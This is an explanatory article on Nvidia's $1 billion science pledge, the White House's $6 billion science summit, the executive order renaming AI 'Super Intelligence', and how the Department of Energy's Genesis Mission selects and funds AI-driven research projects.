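# Nvidia's $1 billion pledge to US science and Washington's push for AI-driven research

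## What did Nvidia announce on 8 October 2026?

On 8 October 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose chips do most of the world's AI computing, announced commitments to US science that it values at $1 billion over five years. It did so in Washington at "Science: A New Golden Age", a White House summit where the Trump administration presented research initiatives worth more than $6 billion. Nvidia promised to support university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve government. The White House counts the pledge towards the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI. President Donald Trump created the programme by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it.

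Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video games, where a computer has to work out the colour of millions of pixels at once. Training an AI model needs the same kind of work, because it consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Many scientific simulations need it too. Nvidia says it employs 19,000 people in the United States and spent $17.1 billion on research and development in its 2026 financial year, the vast majority of it in the country. Its founder, Jensen Huang, is chief executive.

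The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories as well as energy policy and the nuclear arsenal. These laboratories, which include Argonne near Chicago and Los Alamos in New Mexico, run the government's largest scientific computers. Nvidia has long had close ties to them. In October 2025, it announced seven new systems at Argonne and Los Alamos (Nvidia, 2025). It is also working with the department and the software company Oracle on a supercomputer at Argonne that will be the department's largest. When the Genesis Mission began, Nvidia joined as a private partner and named quantum computing, materials science, biology and geothermal energy among the possible areas for collaboration.

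The third party is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across the agencies. In July 2026 its director, Michael Kratsios, addressed a report titled "Science: A New Golden Age" to Trump. The October summit built on that report and was named after it (Edwards, 2026, *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*).

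### The summit and its $6 billion

The White House titled its fact sheet for the day *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). Kratsios went further. According to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026), he called the day "the most transformative day for the American scientific enterprise" since the government reshaped federal research after the Second World War.

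The $6 billion is the total pledged by federal agencies, companies, universities and philanthropies. The largest item in Edwards's breakdown is $2.4 billion from eleven companies, including Nvidia. The next largest is $1 billion from universities, industry and the state of Georgia for scientific computing and for training students and faculty, which is separate from Nvidia's $1 billion. Companies and philanthropies also put more than $310 million into the X-Labs Consortium, which will give federally funded research teams scientific instruments and workspace.

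That breakdown lists no prices for other parts of the package. More than 14 universities in ten states formed the Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium to build and share computers for research. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the name the executive branch has been required to use for AI since an order of 29 September 2026.) Five universities in North and South Carolina set up a smaller hub of the same kind. NASA launched two science and technology initiatives of its own (NASA, 2026). The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university research outside medicine, announced an investment in autonomous laboratories, where machines carry out experiments with little human handling.

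If the headline total counts each priced item once, about $3.7 billion of it comes from outside the federal government. That leaves somewhat more than $2 billion for the agencies' programmes and everything else. Nvidia's pledge is about a sixth of the package.

At a ceremony the same day, Huang received the National Medal of Science, as did Elon Musk, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Lisa Su, who heads Nvidia's rival AMD. Constantin, a reporter for the technology site The Next Web, attributes this to Bloomberg in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (2026) and adds that the summit included more than $100 million for science and engineering education.

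### Compute, credits and promises in kind

Most of the company money at the summit is not money in the ordinary sense, and three terms help in reading the figures.

Compute means computing capacity, which people usually measure in chips or in hours of their use. For example, a research group that keeps 64 GPUs busy for a week has used about 10,750 GPU-hours.

Compute credits are prepaid or free use of a company's computers or AI models, counted in dollars at a price the company sets. A scientist with $10,000 in credits runs jobs on the provider's machines, and the provider deducts each job from the balance. When the balance reaches zero, the work stops or the scientist has to pay to continue. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has run such a scheme since May 2025, for example. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) describes free Claude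 credits for researchers on high-impact projects and names 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners. That scheme is separate from Anthropic's pledge to the Genesis Mission.

The dollar figure on a credit depends heavily on the price used to calculate it. On 27 October, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives government partners a 40% discount on several of its products, according to its *Partnerships* page. If a company counted its credits at list price while a federal agency could buy the same service at 40% off, each dollar of credit would save the agency 60 cents, and $150 million in credits would be worth $90 million in cash. This can happen without bad faith, because the donor sets the price of the credits.

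Credits also don't reserve machine time. "Credits are not capacity", Constantin writes, pointing out that the companies sell the same time to customers who pay commercial rates. Bloomberg had noted that it was unclear how the companies would set computing power aside for scientists. Without a reservation, scientists using free credits could well be the ones who wait when the machines are full.

An in-kind commitment, which is a promise of goods or services rather than cash, is broader than either. It can include credits, chips, software licences or engineers' time. Nvidia has made such commitments to science before. In August 2025 it joined the National Science Foundation in backing a project at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, to build open AI models for scientists. Nextgov's *NVIDIA, NSF join forces with nonprofit to bring AI to scientific research* (2025) reports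 that Nvidia was providing hardware and software "in addition to supplying $77 million". Nvidia, in its own post, describes its support as including GPU systems and a software platform. It is unclear from either passage how much of the $77 million was cash and how much was the price of the machines.

### What Nvidia promised

Nvidia announced "commitments valued at $1 billion" over the next five years, as reported in dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Commits $1 Bln To Advance U.S. Science Over Five Years* (2026). The phrase "valued at" suggests that at least part of the pledge is in kind, since a pledge made entirely in cash would not need it. Huang more loosely called it "a $1 billion investment", and much of the press followed him. For example, Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, calls it a "massive financial pledge".

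*Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest English account of the terms. Nvidia wants to strengthen quantum computing, healthcare and energy security, and it names three uses for the $1 billion.

The first part of the pledge is for university research. *英伟达拟5年投入10亿美元，推动美国“超级智能”科研，布局量子计算、医疗和能源安全*, by the Chinese reporter 杨, describes it as helping US universities get access to computing and AI infrastructure. That sounds like machine time or equipment rather than grants that a department could spend on salaries, though the wording doesn't rule those out.

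The second use is US quantum computing. A quantum computer stores information in quantum states and could solve certain problems far faster than any ordinary computer, but its components make frequent errors that conventional chips must detect and correct. Nvidia sells the conventional side of the system but does not build quantum processors. In October 2025 it introduced NVQLink, a design for connecting GPUs to quantum processors. Brookhaven, Fermilab, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge were among the laboratories that helped develop it, and 17 builders of quantum processors support it, according to insideHPC (2025). Support for quantum computing could therefore take very different forms: research grants, shares in start-ups, or GPUs and software for laboratories that already work with Nvidia.

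The last group is cloud providers that serve government needs. These companies own many computers and rent them out over the internet, and many use large numbers of Nvidia's chips. The published terms do not name the providers or specify whether they will get cash, cheaper hardware or something else.

Nvidia's announcement also included related news that is separate from the $1 billion. The company is a collaborator on several of the federal Genesis Mission's "phase 2" awards announced at the summit, in quantum computing, fusion, accelerator design and microelectronics. It also invited scientists to collaborate on research using its compute and what it calls its "super intelligence infrastructure". It cited more than two decades of work with the national laboratories, including the Argonne supercomputer, which it had announced a year earlier, but did not name the laboratories among the three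 uses of the new pledge.

Nvidia does not say how it will split the $1 billion between the three uses, as Constantin notes, and Lilly also finds no itemised breakdown. The published accounts of the pledge do not include the share in cash, a yearly schedule, the name of any university, quantum company or cloud provider that will receive anything, or any mention of an outside body that will check whether Nvidia delivers.

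The missing split is probably the most serious of these gaps. Nvidia could satisfy the announcement by putting $800 million of GPU time into universities, or by putting $800 million into cloud companies and leaving universities and quantum laboratories to share the rest. Those programmes would be very different for scientists. The announcement also gives no schedule. An even spread would come to $200 million a year, but Nvidia could keep its word while delivering most of the value in the fifth year, by which point today's chips will be old and the present administration will have left office. And because Nvidia stated no method of valuation, an outsider who added up everything it had handed over would still have to guess at the prices.

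### The White House's version of the same billion

The White House instead describes Nvidia's $1 billion as the largest share of the $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits that eleven partners have committed to the Genesis Mission Consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Companies and other partners use the Consortium, which dates from February 2026, to supply tools, computing and expertise to the federal programme.

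Nvidia's list of uses only partly fits that description. Compute for universities could well be provided as credits. But an investment in quantum computing is not obviously a credit, and support for cloud providers appears to go to companies, not to the Consortium or its scientists. Yet the White House total is correct only if the entire $1 billion counts.

The two accounts could both be true. Nvidia earns its money mainly by selling chips, so it may need cloud providers to supply the computing time it promised. It could pay them or sell them hardware cheaply, and they would issue the credits to researchers. The quantum part might likewise consist of GPU time and software for groups that build quantum machines. If so, nearly all of the pledge would reach scientists as tools or credits, though less directly than the White House's summary implies.

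But the same words would also cover a purchase of shares in a quantum start-up. Nvidia would then own the shares, the start-up would have the cash, and the Consortium would have nothing to hand out. The published terms don't show which reading is right, so it's unclear how much of the $1 billion a researcher in the federal programme could ever apply for. A simpler explanation is that the White House put one label on eleven rather different promises, and the list of donors makes that fairly plausible.

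### The eleven company pledges

The amounts below follow Edwards. A dash means that this list gives the amount alone.

| Company | Pledge | Duration and form |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | Five years; university research, US quantum computing, cloud providers serving government |
| AMD | $500 million | – |
| OpenAI | $200 million | – |
| Anthropic | $150 million | Three years |
| Google | $150 million | – |
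| AMP | $100 million | – |
| Emerald AI | $100 million | – |
| Amazon Web Services | $50 million | Up to this amount, in credits, over three years |
| Armada | $50 million | – |
| Crusoe | $50 million | – |
| Micron | $50 million | – |

The eleven figures add up to exactly $2.4 billion. (Some early coverage, including Constantin's, credited that whole sum to the five biggest donors, whose pledges come to $2 billion. The six smaller ones supply the other $400 million.)

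The White House's $2.4 billion total combines pledges with different terms. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, committed "up to" $50 million in credits over three years, according to the company's release as carried by Targeted News Service, and the total includes the full $50 million. Anthropic's $150 million covers three years, or $50 million a year if it spreads the pledge evenly, while Nvidia's pledge covers five. Because the periods differ, dividing the total by three or by five would not give a correct annual budget for the Genesis Mission.

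The label "AI tools and compute credits" doesn't describe very well what some of the companies have to give. Compute credits are an ordinary product for Amazon and Google, which rent out computers, and for OpenAI and Anthropic, which charge for access to AI models by usage. But Nvidia, AMD and Micron, which together account for $1.55 billion, almost two-thirds of the $2.4 billion total, are primarily chip makers. Micron makes memory chips, and it is hard to see how a researcher would use $50 million of credit there except to get hardware. Emerald AI, which makes software for managing data centres' electricity demand, is another odd fit. These companies may have good things to give, but scientists can't tell from the label what they will receive for most of the money, including Nvidia's part.

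Nvidia has continued to release tools for scientists since the summit. One is Nemotron for Science, which combines scientific applications of one of its open AI models with an open chemistry dataset and instructions for further training, so that researchers can build specialised AI agents. Nvidia's summary of the release does not mention the $1 billion, so the release is not evidence that Nvidia has begun delivering on the pledge.

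## Why is it called "super intelligence"?

Jensen Huang says the pledge puts "advanced Super Intelligence in the hands of America's scientists". A year earlier, Nvidia would have called the same technology "AI". The new name comes from the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September, nine days before the science summit.

### Trump's search for a name

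On 19 September, Trump asked his social media followers to choose between "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (Tech Times UK, 2026). "Superior" came first with 41% of more than 64,000 votes on Truth Social, and did about as well among more than 226,000 voters on X. He then dropped "Supreme", citing its association with the Supreme Court, and held a run-off in which "Superior" led again. But on 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would use "super", which had not been an option in either poll. In a further Truth Social poll, "super" beat "superior" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

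At the UN, Trump objected mainly to the word "artificial", which he said "makes intelligence fake", while the technology is "not fake. It's actually amazing" (Schwartz, 2026, *'Artificial' or 'super'?*). "Artificial" can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, but it can also mean made by people, as in artificial light. The White House makes a somewhat better argument in its fact sheet on the order, which Stanciuc summarises as saying that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. That complaint has some basis, because the computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the name in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, in which he described making machines simulate intelligence.

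The order itself relies on a third reason, capability. The White House argues that frontier systems, the most advanced AI models, do far more than people imagined when the old term came into use, and that they increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Newsweek). This argument is about the most advanced models, but the order applies the name to all AI models.

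### What the order makes agencies do

The order covers agencies' official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials. The law firm Wiley stresses in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that agencies have to make the change only to the "maximum extent permitted by law", and only in what they write from now on. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

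If the Department of Energy announces a new model for designing alloys, its press office has to call the model SI. A grant agreement that the department signed in August still uses "AI". The US Code also has a section headed "Department of Energy artificial intelligence research program", and only Congress can change that heading.

The administration had used the old term until shortly before. Trump's November 2025 order creating the Genesis Mission, which Ballotpedia reproduces in *Executive Order* (2025), describes a race to develop "artificial intelligence (AI)". In June 2026 he signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which the Federal Register published as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security".

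The order defines Super Intelligence as the technologies and systems "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing federal statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. That statute defines AI as a "machine-based system" that, given objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". "SI" therefore currently covers exactly what "AI" covered on 28 September. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026), an analysis for the IAPP, the privacy profession's association, therefore describes the immediate change as "linguistic".

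This could change, because the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose legislation with a federal definition of SI, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. It is unclear whether he met the 28 November deadline. Eight days after the deadline, Giella was still explaining the term with the definition that the order borrows.

The content of that proposal matters more than the name. If Congress merely swapped one term for the other, the change would have no practical effect. But a definition based on the order's language on frontier capabilities might cover only the most powerful general models, and a law that authorises research on "SI" could then leave out many of the smaller, specialised programs that scientists use. Wiley's list of statutes that a new definition might affect includes authorisations for AI research at the National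 Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. The firm expects Kratsios to build on a speech he gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September, in which he praised SI's potential for growth and scientific discovery and opposed new international governance structures. That speech is about policy, so it gives few clues about which systems he would count as SI.

### The older meaning of superintelligence

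AI researchers already used the word, usually written as one word without capitals. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made "superintelligence" the standard term, mainly through his 2014 book of that name. He defines it roughly as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

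The older definition requires a system to be much better than people and to be better at nearly everything, while the definition in the order requires neither.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, shows the difference. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. AlphaFold takes the sequence of amino acids and predicts the position of each part of the folded chain. It easily counts as SI under the order because it is a machine-based system, people set its objective, and its predictions influence the real world, for example when a chemist uses them to decide which drug molecule to make.

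The same model is not superintelligent in the older sense, which requires breadth as well as performance. It is far better than any person at its one task, since nobody can work out a protein's shape from a sequence of several hundred amino acids, and finding a single structure by experiment can take months or years. But it can't plan the chemist's next experiment, write up the results or respond to peer reviewers.

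A spam filter also passes the order's test, though it is better than a person only at speed. A machine of the kind Good imagined, which could outthink all of humanity, would pass too. Because the official term covers both and almost everything in between, someone who reads that an agency has bought "SI" can't tell how capable the system is.

### Objections to the new name

Critics mainly object to this ambiguity. The day after Trump's UN speech, Tech Times UK pointed out that the term already meant a hypothetical machine that surpasses human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It also cited Axios, which said it was unclear whether Trump meant the term in that sense.

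The confusion has practical consequences because people are also arguing about superintelligence in the older sense. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Giella reports. Sanders presumably doesn't want to ban all AI, but a ban on "Super Intelligence" would do that under the executive branch's current use of the term.

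Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wants to keep the word for its earlier meaning. He said on 1 December that from next year Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it was referring to a frontier language model that had reached the "high bar" of superintelligence or was close to it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already signed an order on 30 September under which the state's agencies continue to say "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government".

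Dickey raises a more mundane problem that may well affect more people. Organisations will see "SI" in federal documents but "AI" in state laws, contracts, suppliers' questionnaires and their own policies, and they will have to work out each time whether the two terms refer to the same systems. A university that applies for Nvidia-backed computing could easily find both terms in one set of paperwork. Scientists also have reason to be annoyed, since they have long used "SI" for the International System of Units, the modern metric system.

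Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, defended the new name to Giella, saying it acknowledges the industry's move from specialised algorithms towards more versatile systems. But Zidkia uses the older definition, and a name that describes where a technology is heading is a poor label for what it does now. Calling today's programs super intelligence would also leave the government without a separate term for the machines Wang is worried about.

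### Uneven use among agencies

In Giella's judgement, officials had mostly complied by early December, but the websites of major departments were using both terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced Genesis Mission awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their descriptions. One is MAESTRO, short for "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization".

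The project names are weak evidence that anyone disobeyed the order. Research teams probably chose them, perhaps before the order existed, and changing one to "Multi-agent SI Expert" would break its acronym. The Pax Silica page looks more like an incomplete edit. The White House website also still uses "AI". The menu above its fact sheet on the order (2026) lists "Lead the World in AI" first under "Top Priorities".

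Other agencies are revising their language more methodically. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards for AI, has posted a notice that it is updating its communications to include the new term, according to Wiley.

Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and on 4 December he said that "super" was "a much more accurate term". He also said that the technology "might be too super" sometimes and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". This caution is closer to the older meaning of "superintelligence" than anything in the order's definition.

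### Nvidia's change of vocabulary

No company has to follow the order, but Nvidia adopted the new term. Huang and other company leaders signed a voluntary accord the day the order was signed, but *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats it as a separate document.

Nvidia has changed how it describes the same sort of equipment. In October 2025, it announced an "AI supercomputer" for Argonne and described its systems for the national laboratories as part of America's "AI infrastructure". On 8 October 2026, Constantin reports, it invited scientists to use its "super intelligence infrastructure", and Huang's statement capitalized "Super Intelligence", as the White House prefers. Chips and software had improved in the meantime, but there is no sign that Nvidia had a new category of product that needed a new name.

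*英伟达承诺5年投入10亿美元助力美国“超级智能”* (2026), an article by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, cites media reports that Nvidia and other technology giants increasingly use "super intelligence" to mean AI, in line with the administration's preference. Nvidia had an obvious reason to use its host's term, since it was announcing a gift at a White House event. The logo on its newsroom pages, where there is less reason to change the wording, still carries the label "Artificial Intelligence Computing Leadership".

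The substitution makes the pledge sound larger than it is. "Advanced Super Intelligence in the hands of America's scientists" suggests machines that surpass the scientists, but the order's definition also covers an ordinary image classifier.

### Huang's argument from science to jobs

Huang also gave a reason why the country should care about the pledge. Written out step by step, with one link that he leaves unstated, his argument is:

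1. Nvidia gives American scientists advanced AI.
2. With it, they make breakthroughs in medicine, energy and materials sooner.
3. Those breakthroughs give the United States scientific leadership (the unstated link).
4. Scientific leadership turns into industrial leadership.
5. Innovation turns into "jobs and opportunity for generations".

In the statement Constantin quotes, Huang asserts all of this without arguing for any of it. That is normal for a press release, but some of the steps are more doubtful than others.

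The first is a promise that Nvidia can choose to keep. For the second, Nvidia can point to cases such as its quantum software, which shortened design work at the physics laboratory Fermilab in September. But individual cases don't settle whether AI speeds up science as a whole.

The third step is harder than it looks because leadership is relative. If American, Chinese and European laboratories all work twice as fast, medicine and energy research gain a great deal, but the United States gains no lead. Huang would need to show that American scientists get better tools than their rivals, or use them better. He cannot take this for granted, because Nvidia sells its products to customers around the world.

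The fourth step has historical support. Trump's Genesis Mission order, as reproduced by Ballotpedia, starts from the same idea, that discovery and innovation "have driven American progress and prosperity" since the country's founding. American research in computing and biotechnology led to large American industries. But engineers at Bell Labs in New Jersey built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and China now makes most of the world's solar panels. Where an industry ends up also depends on factories, energy prices, finance and trade policy, which a grant of computing time doesn't change.

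Nvidia is more concrete about jobs in *NVIDIA and Partners Expand US Manufacturing, Create Jobs and Invest in American Workers*, which describes work with its suppliers to produce more computing systems and components in the United States. The company says this will create manufacturing jobs. Those jobs come from building Nvidia's computers and would exist even if no scientist ever discovered anything with them, so they don't support the claim that discoveries lead to employment. In another release, Nvidia says its platforms are expanding US "productivity", which means more output from each hour of work. Higher productivity can create jobs if demand grows fast enough, but it can also let a company lead its industry with fewer employees.

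## What is the Genesis Mission, and how does it work?

Trump created the Genesis Mission with an executive order signed on 24 November 2025 and published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It is based on the claim that the US government holds the world's largest collection of scientific datasets, built up over decades of publicly funded research. The programme will use that data to train scientific foundation models, large AI models that researchers can adapt to many problems in a field. It will also build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to test hypotheses and automate parts of research. Trump compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb and led to the Department of Energy's laboratories.

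The order's stated aims are faster discovery, stronger national security, "energy dominance", more productive workers and a better return on public research spending. The programme's best-known goal, to double the productivity of American research within a decade, comes from a same-day Department of Energy (2025) release and is not in the order.

Energy secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying out the order. Kratsios, as science adviser, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the programme.

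The order counts its deadlines in days from the signature, which gives these dates:

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the federal and industry computing available |
| 24 March 2026 | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct |
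| 21 August 2026 | Demonstrate a first working version of the research platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

By the August deadline, Wright only has to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, and only if money is available, since the order provides no funding. The annual report must cover measurable scientific advances and the results of partnerships with companies. It would be very useful to outsiders, but the order does not require anyone to publish it.

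### The research platform

The American Science and Security Platform is the main thing the order tells the department to build. It has six parts: supercomputers and secure cloud computing, AI agents and the software to run them, simulation and design tools, foundation models for particular scientific fields, datasets, and equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes these together as a "single, coordinated SI-driven discovery system".

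The laboratories already had many of these parts, but a chemist who wanted to combine an X-ray instrument in California, a computer in Illinois and a dataset in Tennessee could easily face three sets of accounts, file formats and security rules. The American Science Cloud, a shared online environment, should remove much of that work. Brian Spears, the programme's technical director, says in GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research* that it offers advanced tools to researchers who would otherwise build separate AI systems.

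The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a set of slides from March, describes the cloud's design. Researchers find data and models in catalogues. Other services train and run the models and carry out simulations, while an agent framework passes work from one service to the next. A security layer checks each user's identity and allots computing time. The first infrastructure partners include the supercomputing centres at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley, the high-speed network that links the laboratories, and a team from the laboratories' large experimental facilities. The department has organised staff from its 17 laboratories into teams for data, infrastructure and models.

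It is less clear how much of this works. The department made its first awards for building the platform, worth over $320 million, in December 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). In March 2026 an expert group was still devising the plan for cybersecurity and vetting users. Shortly before the department chose its first research projects in July, the think tank IFP still described the American Science Cloud as "to-be-built" in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. The July funding round then gave 342 organisations access to the cloud, GovCIO Media reports. They probably got an early version, and giving them access falls short of the demonstration that the order called for by August.

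### One project in the loop

Officials often describe the platform as a loop, meaning that the result of an experiment goes back into the AI model that suggested it, so that the next suggestion is better. Gil speaks of "one closed-loop system" in insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum 'Genesis Mission' Research Platform* (2025), and Spears of "closed, self-reinforcing loops".

For example, the programme's AXIS project, led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, aims to find more efficient ways to extract rare-earth elements from American sources. These metals are essential for strong magnets, but they are so alike chemically that they are hard to separate. The team will design redox-active ligands, molecules that hold a metal ion and change how tightly they hold it when they gain or lose an electron. An electric current can therefore make them pick up a metal and later release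 it.

With the platform's parts, a round of this work could go as follows. (The numbers are only illustrative, and the team's own plan may differ.)

1. The team collects existing measurements of how strongly known ligands bind each metal, and puts them into a common format.
2. On a laboratory supercomputer, it trains a chemistry model to predict the strength of binding from a molecule's structure.
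3. An AI agent uses the model to screen a million possible ligands and keeps the best 1,000.
4. The supercomputer simulates those 1,000 with slower and more accurate physics, which leaves 20.
5. An automated laboratory makes the 20 molecules and measures how well each separates neighbouring metals.
6. The measurements, including the failures, go back into the dataset, and the team retrains the model.

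The sixth step feeds the experimental results back into the model. If the model wrongly favours some family of molecules, the experiments expose the mistake and the next version can avoid it.

Faster computers shorten only part of each round in the example. Suppose a round takes ten days, nine of them in the laboratory. Computing that runs ten times faster cuts the round to 9.1 days, while a robot that halves the laboratory work cuts it to 5.5. This is a good reason for the order to cover robotic laboratories as well as supercomputers. A gift of GPU time, such as Nvidia's, therefore mainly helps with steps two to four.

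Researchers at the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in Berkeley, have already used the platform to speed up their work, according to *American Science and Security Cloud*. They also lead SYNAPS-I, a Genesis Mission project developing a foundation model for X-ray and neutron images.

### Who sets the challenges

Government officials choose the problems. The order told Wright to propose at least 20 "challenges of national importance" in fields that had to include manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. Kratsios then had 30 days to review the list and work with other agencies to expand it. Wright must update it every year in consultation with those agencies. Both men may consult scientists outside government, but the order does not require it.

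By March 2026, the department had published 26 challenges. A few have numerical targets. For the electricity grid, the department wants AI to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and to improve cost and reliability "by up to 10 percent", though an improvement of only 1% would also meet that second target. For new materials, it wants to cut development times from decades to months. Other challenges have only a general aim, such as recentring microelectronics in America.

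At the programme's first summit in July, Kratsios announced a broader set of challenges that go well beyond energy, as Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. Researchers looking for the causes of chronic disease, for example, will be able to use data from the health department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Science Foundation. Other challenges include detecting biological threats early and designing weapons faster.

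### How teams compete for money

The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) sets out the rules for the department's competition. Applicants had to choose from 21 topics, of which 17 were national challenges and four were technical needs that many projects share, such as cybersecurity. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, handles the security-focused challenges separately.

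A Phase I award pays a small team $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. The team has to build a research process that uses AI and measure whether the AI gives a real advantage. The department uses these measurements to decide whether a larger investment makes sense. It makes a "go/no-go" decision after six months, or up to three months later if a team needs time to finish an experiment. Teams that pass may apply for Phase II, but the department expects to choose only a small fraction of them, and the other projects end.

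A Phase II award pays a large team for three years to pursue work that already looks promising. In 2026, teams that thought they had already met the Phase I goals could apply directly for Phase II. The department aims to spend at three to five times the Phase I rate. Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months equal about $667,000 to $1 million a year. Three times the low end is $2 million a year and five times the high end is $5 million, so a three-year award would total $6 million to $15 million, although the rules allow exceptions.

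The rules on partners favour companies in the larger awards. A Phase I team needs members from at least two of three groups: national laboratories, industry, and universities or non-profits. A Phase II team must include a national laboratory and a company, while a university is "strongly encouraged" but optional. The department envisages that the companies on a project could together receive up to 20% of the requested budget. Companies must pay at least 20% of the cost of their own research, and any participant doing demonstration or commercial work must contribute 50%.

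A company can also join without taking any money, and it still counts towards the required mix of partners if the proposal defines its intellectual contribution. A chip maker could therefore fill the industry place on a Phase II team by lending engineers, and learn early what scientists want from its next products.

After reviewers judge applications on merit, the department can also consider policy factors, which since April have included the availability of computing. That seems sensible, because even an excellent proposal is of little use if no computer has the capacity to run it. Donated computing could therefore affect how many projects the department can support, and perhaps which ones.

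The deadline for Phase I teams to apply for Phase II looks too early. In its March slides, the department set it for 17 December 2026. But it announced its first selections on 22 July, so the earliest six-month review would fall in late January 2027. Unless the deadline moves, teams will have to apply before they know whether they are eligible. The department marked the date as subject to change.

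### The July and October awards

The competition drew the largest response to any funding opportunity in the Department of Energy's history, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department selected 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. But companies are the largest group among the 342 institutions involved, with 157, followed by universities with 142.

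The largest July project is a three-year effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Its $60 million in funding is four times the top of the usual range. The project appears to be Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory. Penn State, one of the partners, calls Prometheus the first recipient of a Phase II award.

On 8 October, the day of the White House science summit, the department added six Phase I projects and 12 Phase II projects. The Phase II projects are worth $159 million, an average of $13.25 million each, which is close to the upper limit. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year portfolio at 297 projects, one more than the total of these 18 and the 278 announced earlier. The department may have added a project between the two announcements, though that is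 a guess.

The awards appear to exceed the $293.76 million the department had for the competition. If Prometheus was the only Phase II award in July, the 296 projects comprise 283 in Phase I, which would cost between $142 million and $212 million, and 13 in Phase II, which cost $219 million. The total would then be at least $360 million. The awards fit the budget if the department pays for Phase II one year at a time. A third of the $219 million is $73 million, which would bring the first-year cost to between $215 million and $285 million. The remaining Phase II money, about $146 million, would depend on what Congress provides in later years.

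Selection in July didn't guarantee money either. The department still had to negotiate terms with each team, and reserved the right to withdraw a selection for any reason during the talks.

### Three of the projects

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads a Phase II project to build a digital twin of SPARC, its fusion demonstration device. SPARC is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a gas hotter than the core of the sun. If the gas becomes unstable, it can escape the magnetic field and damage the walls. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular machine that engineers keep correcting with measurements from the real one. Operators can test a setting on the twin and run the experiment only if the simulated gas stays stable. Conventional simulations of such gases can be very slow, so a fast AI approximation would be valuable if it is accurate near the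 conditions where the gas becomes unstable.

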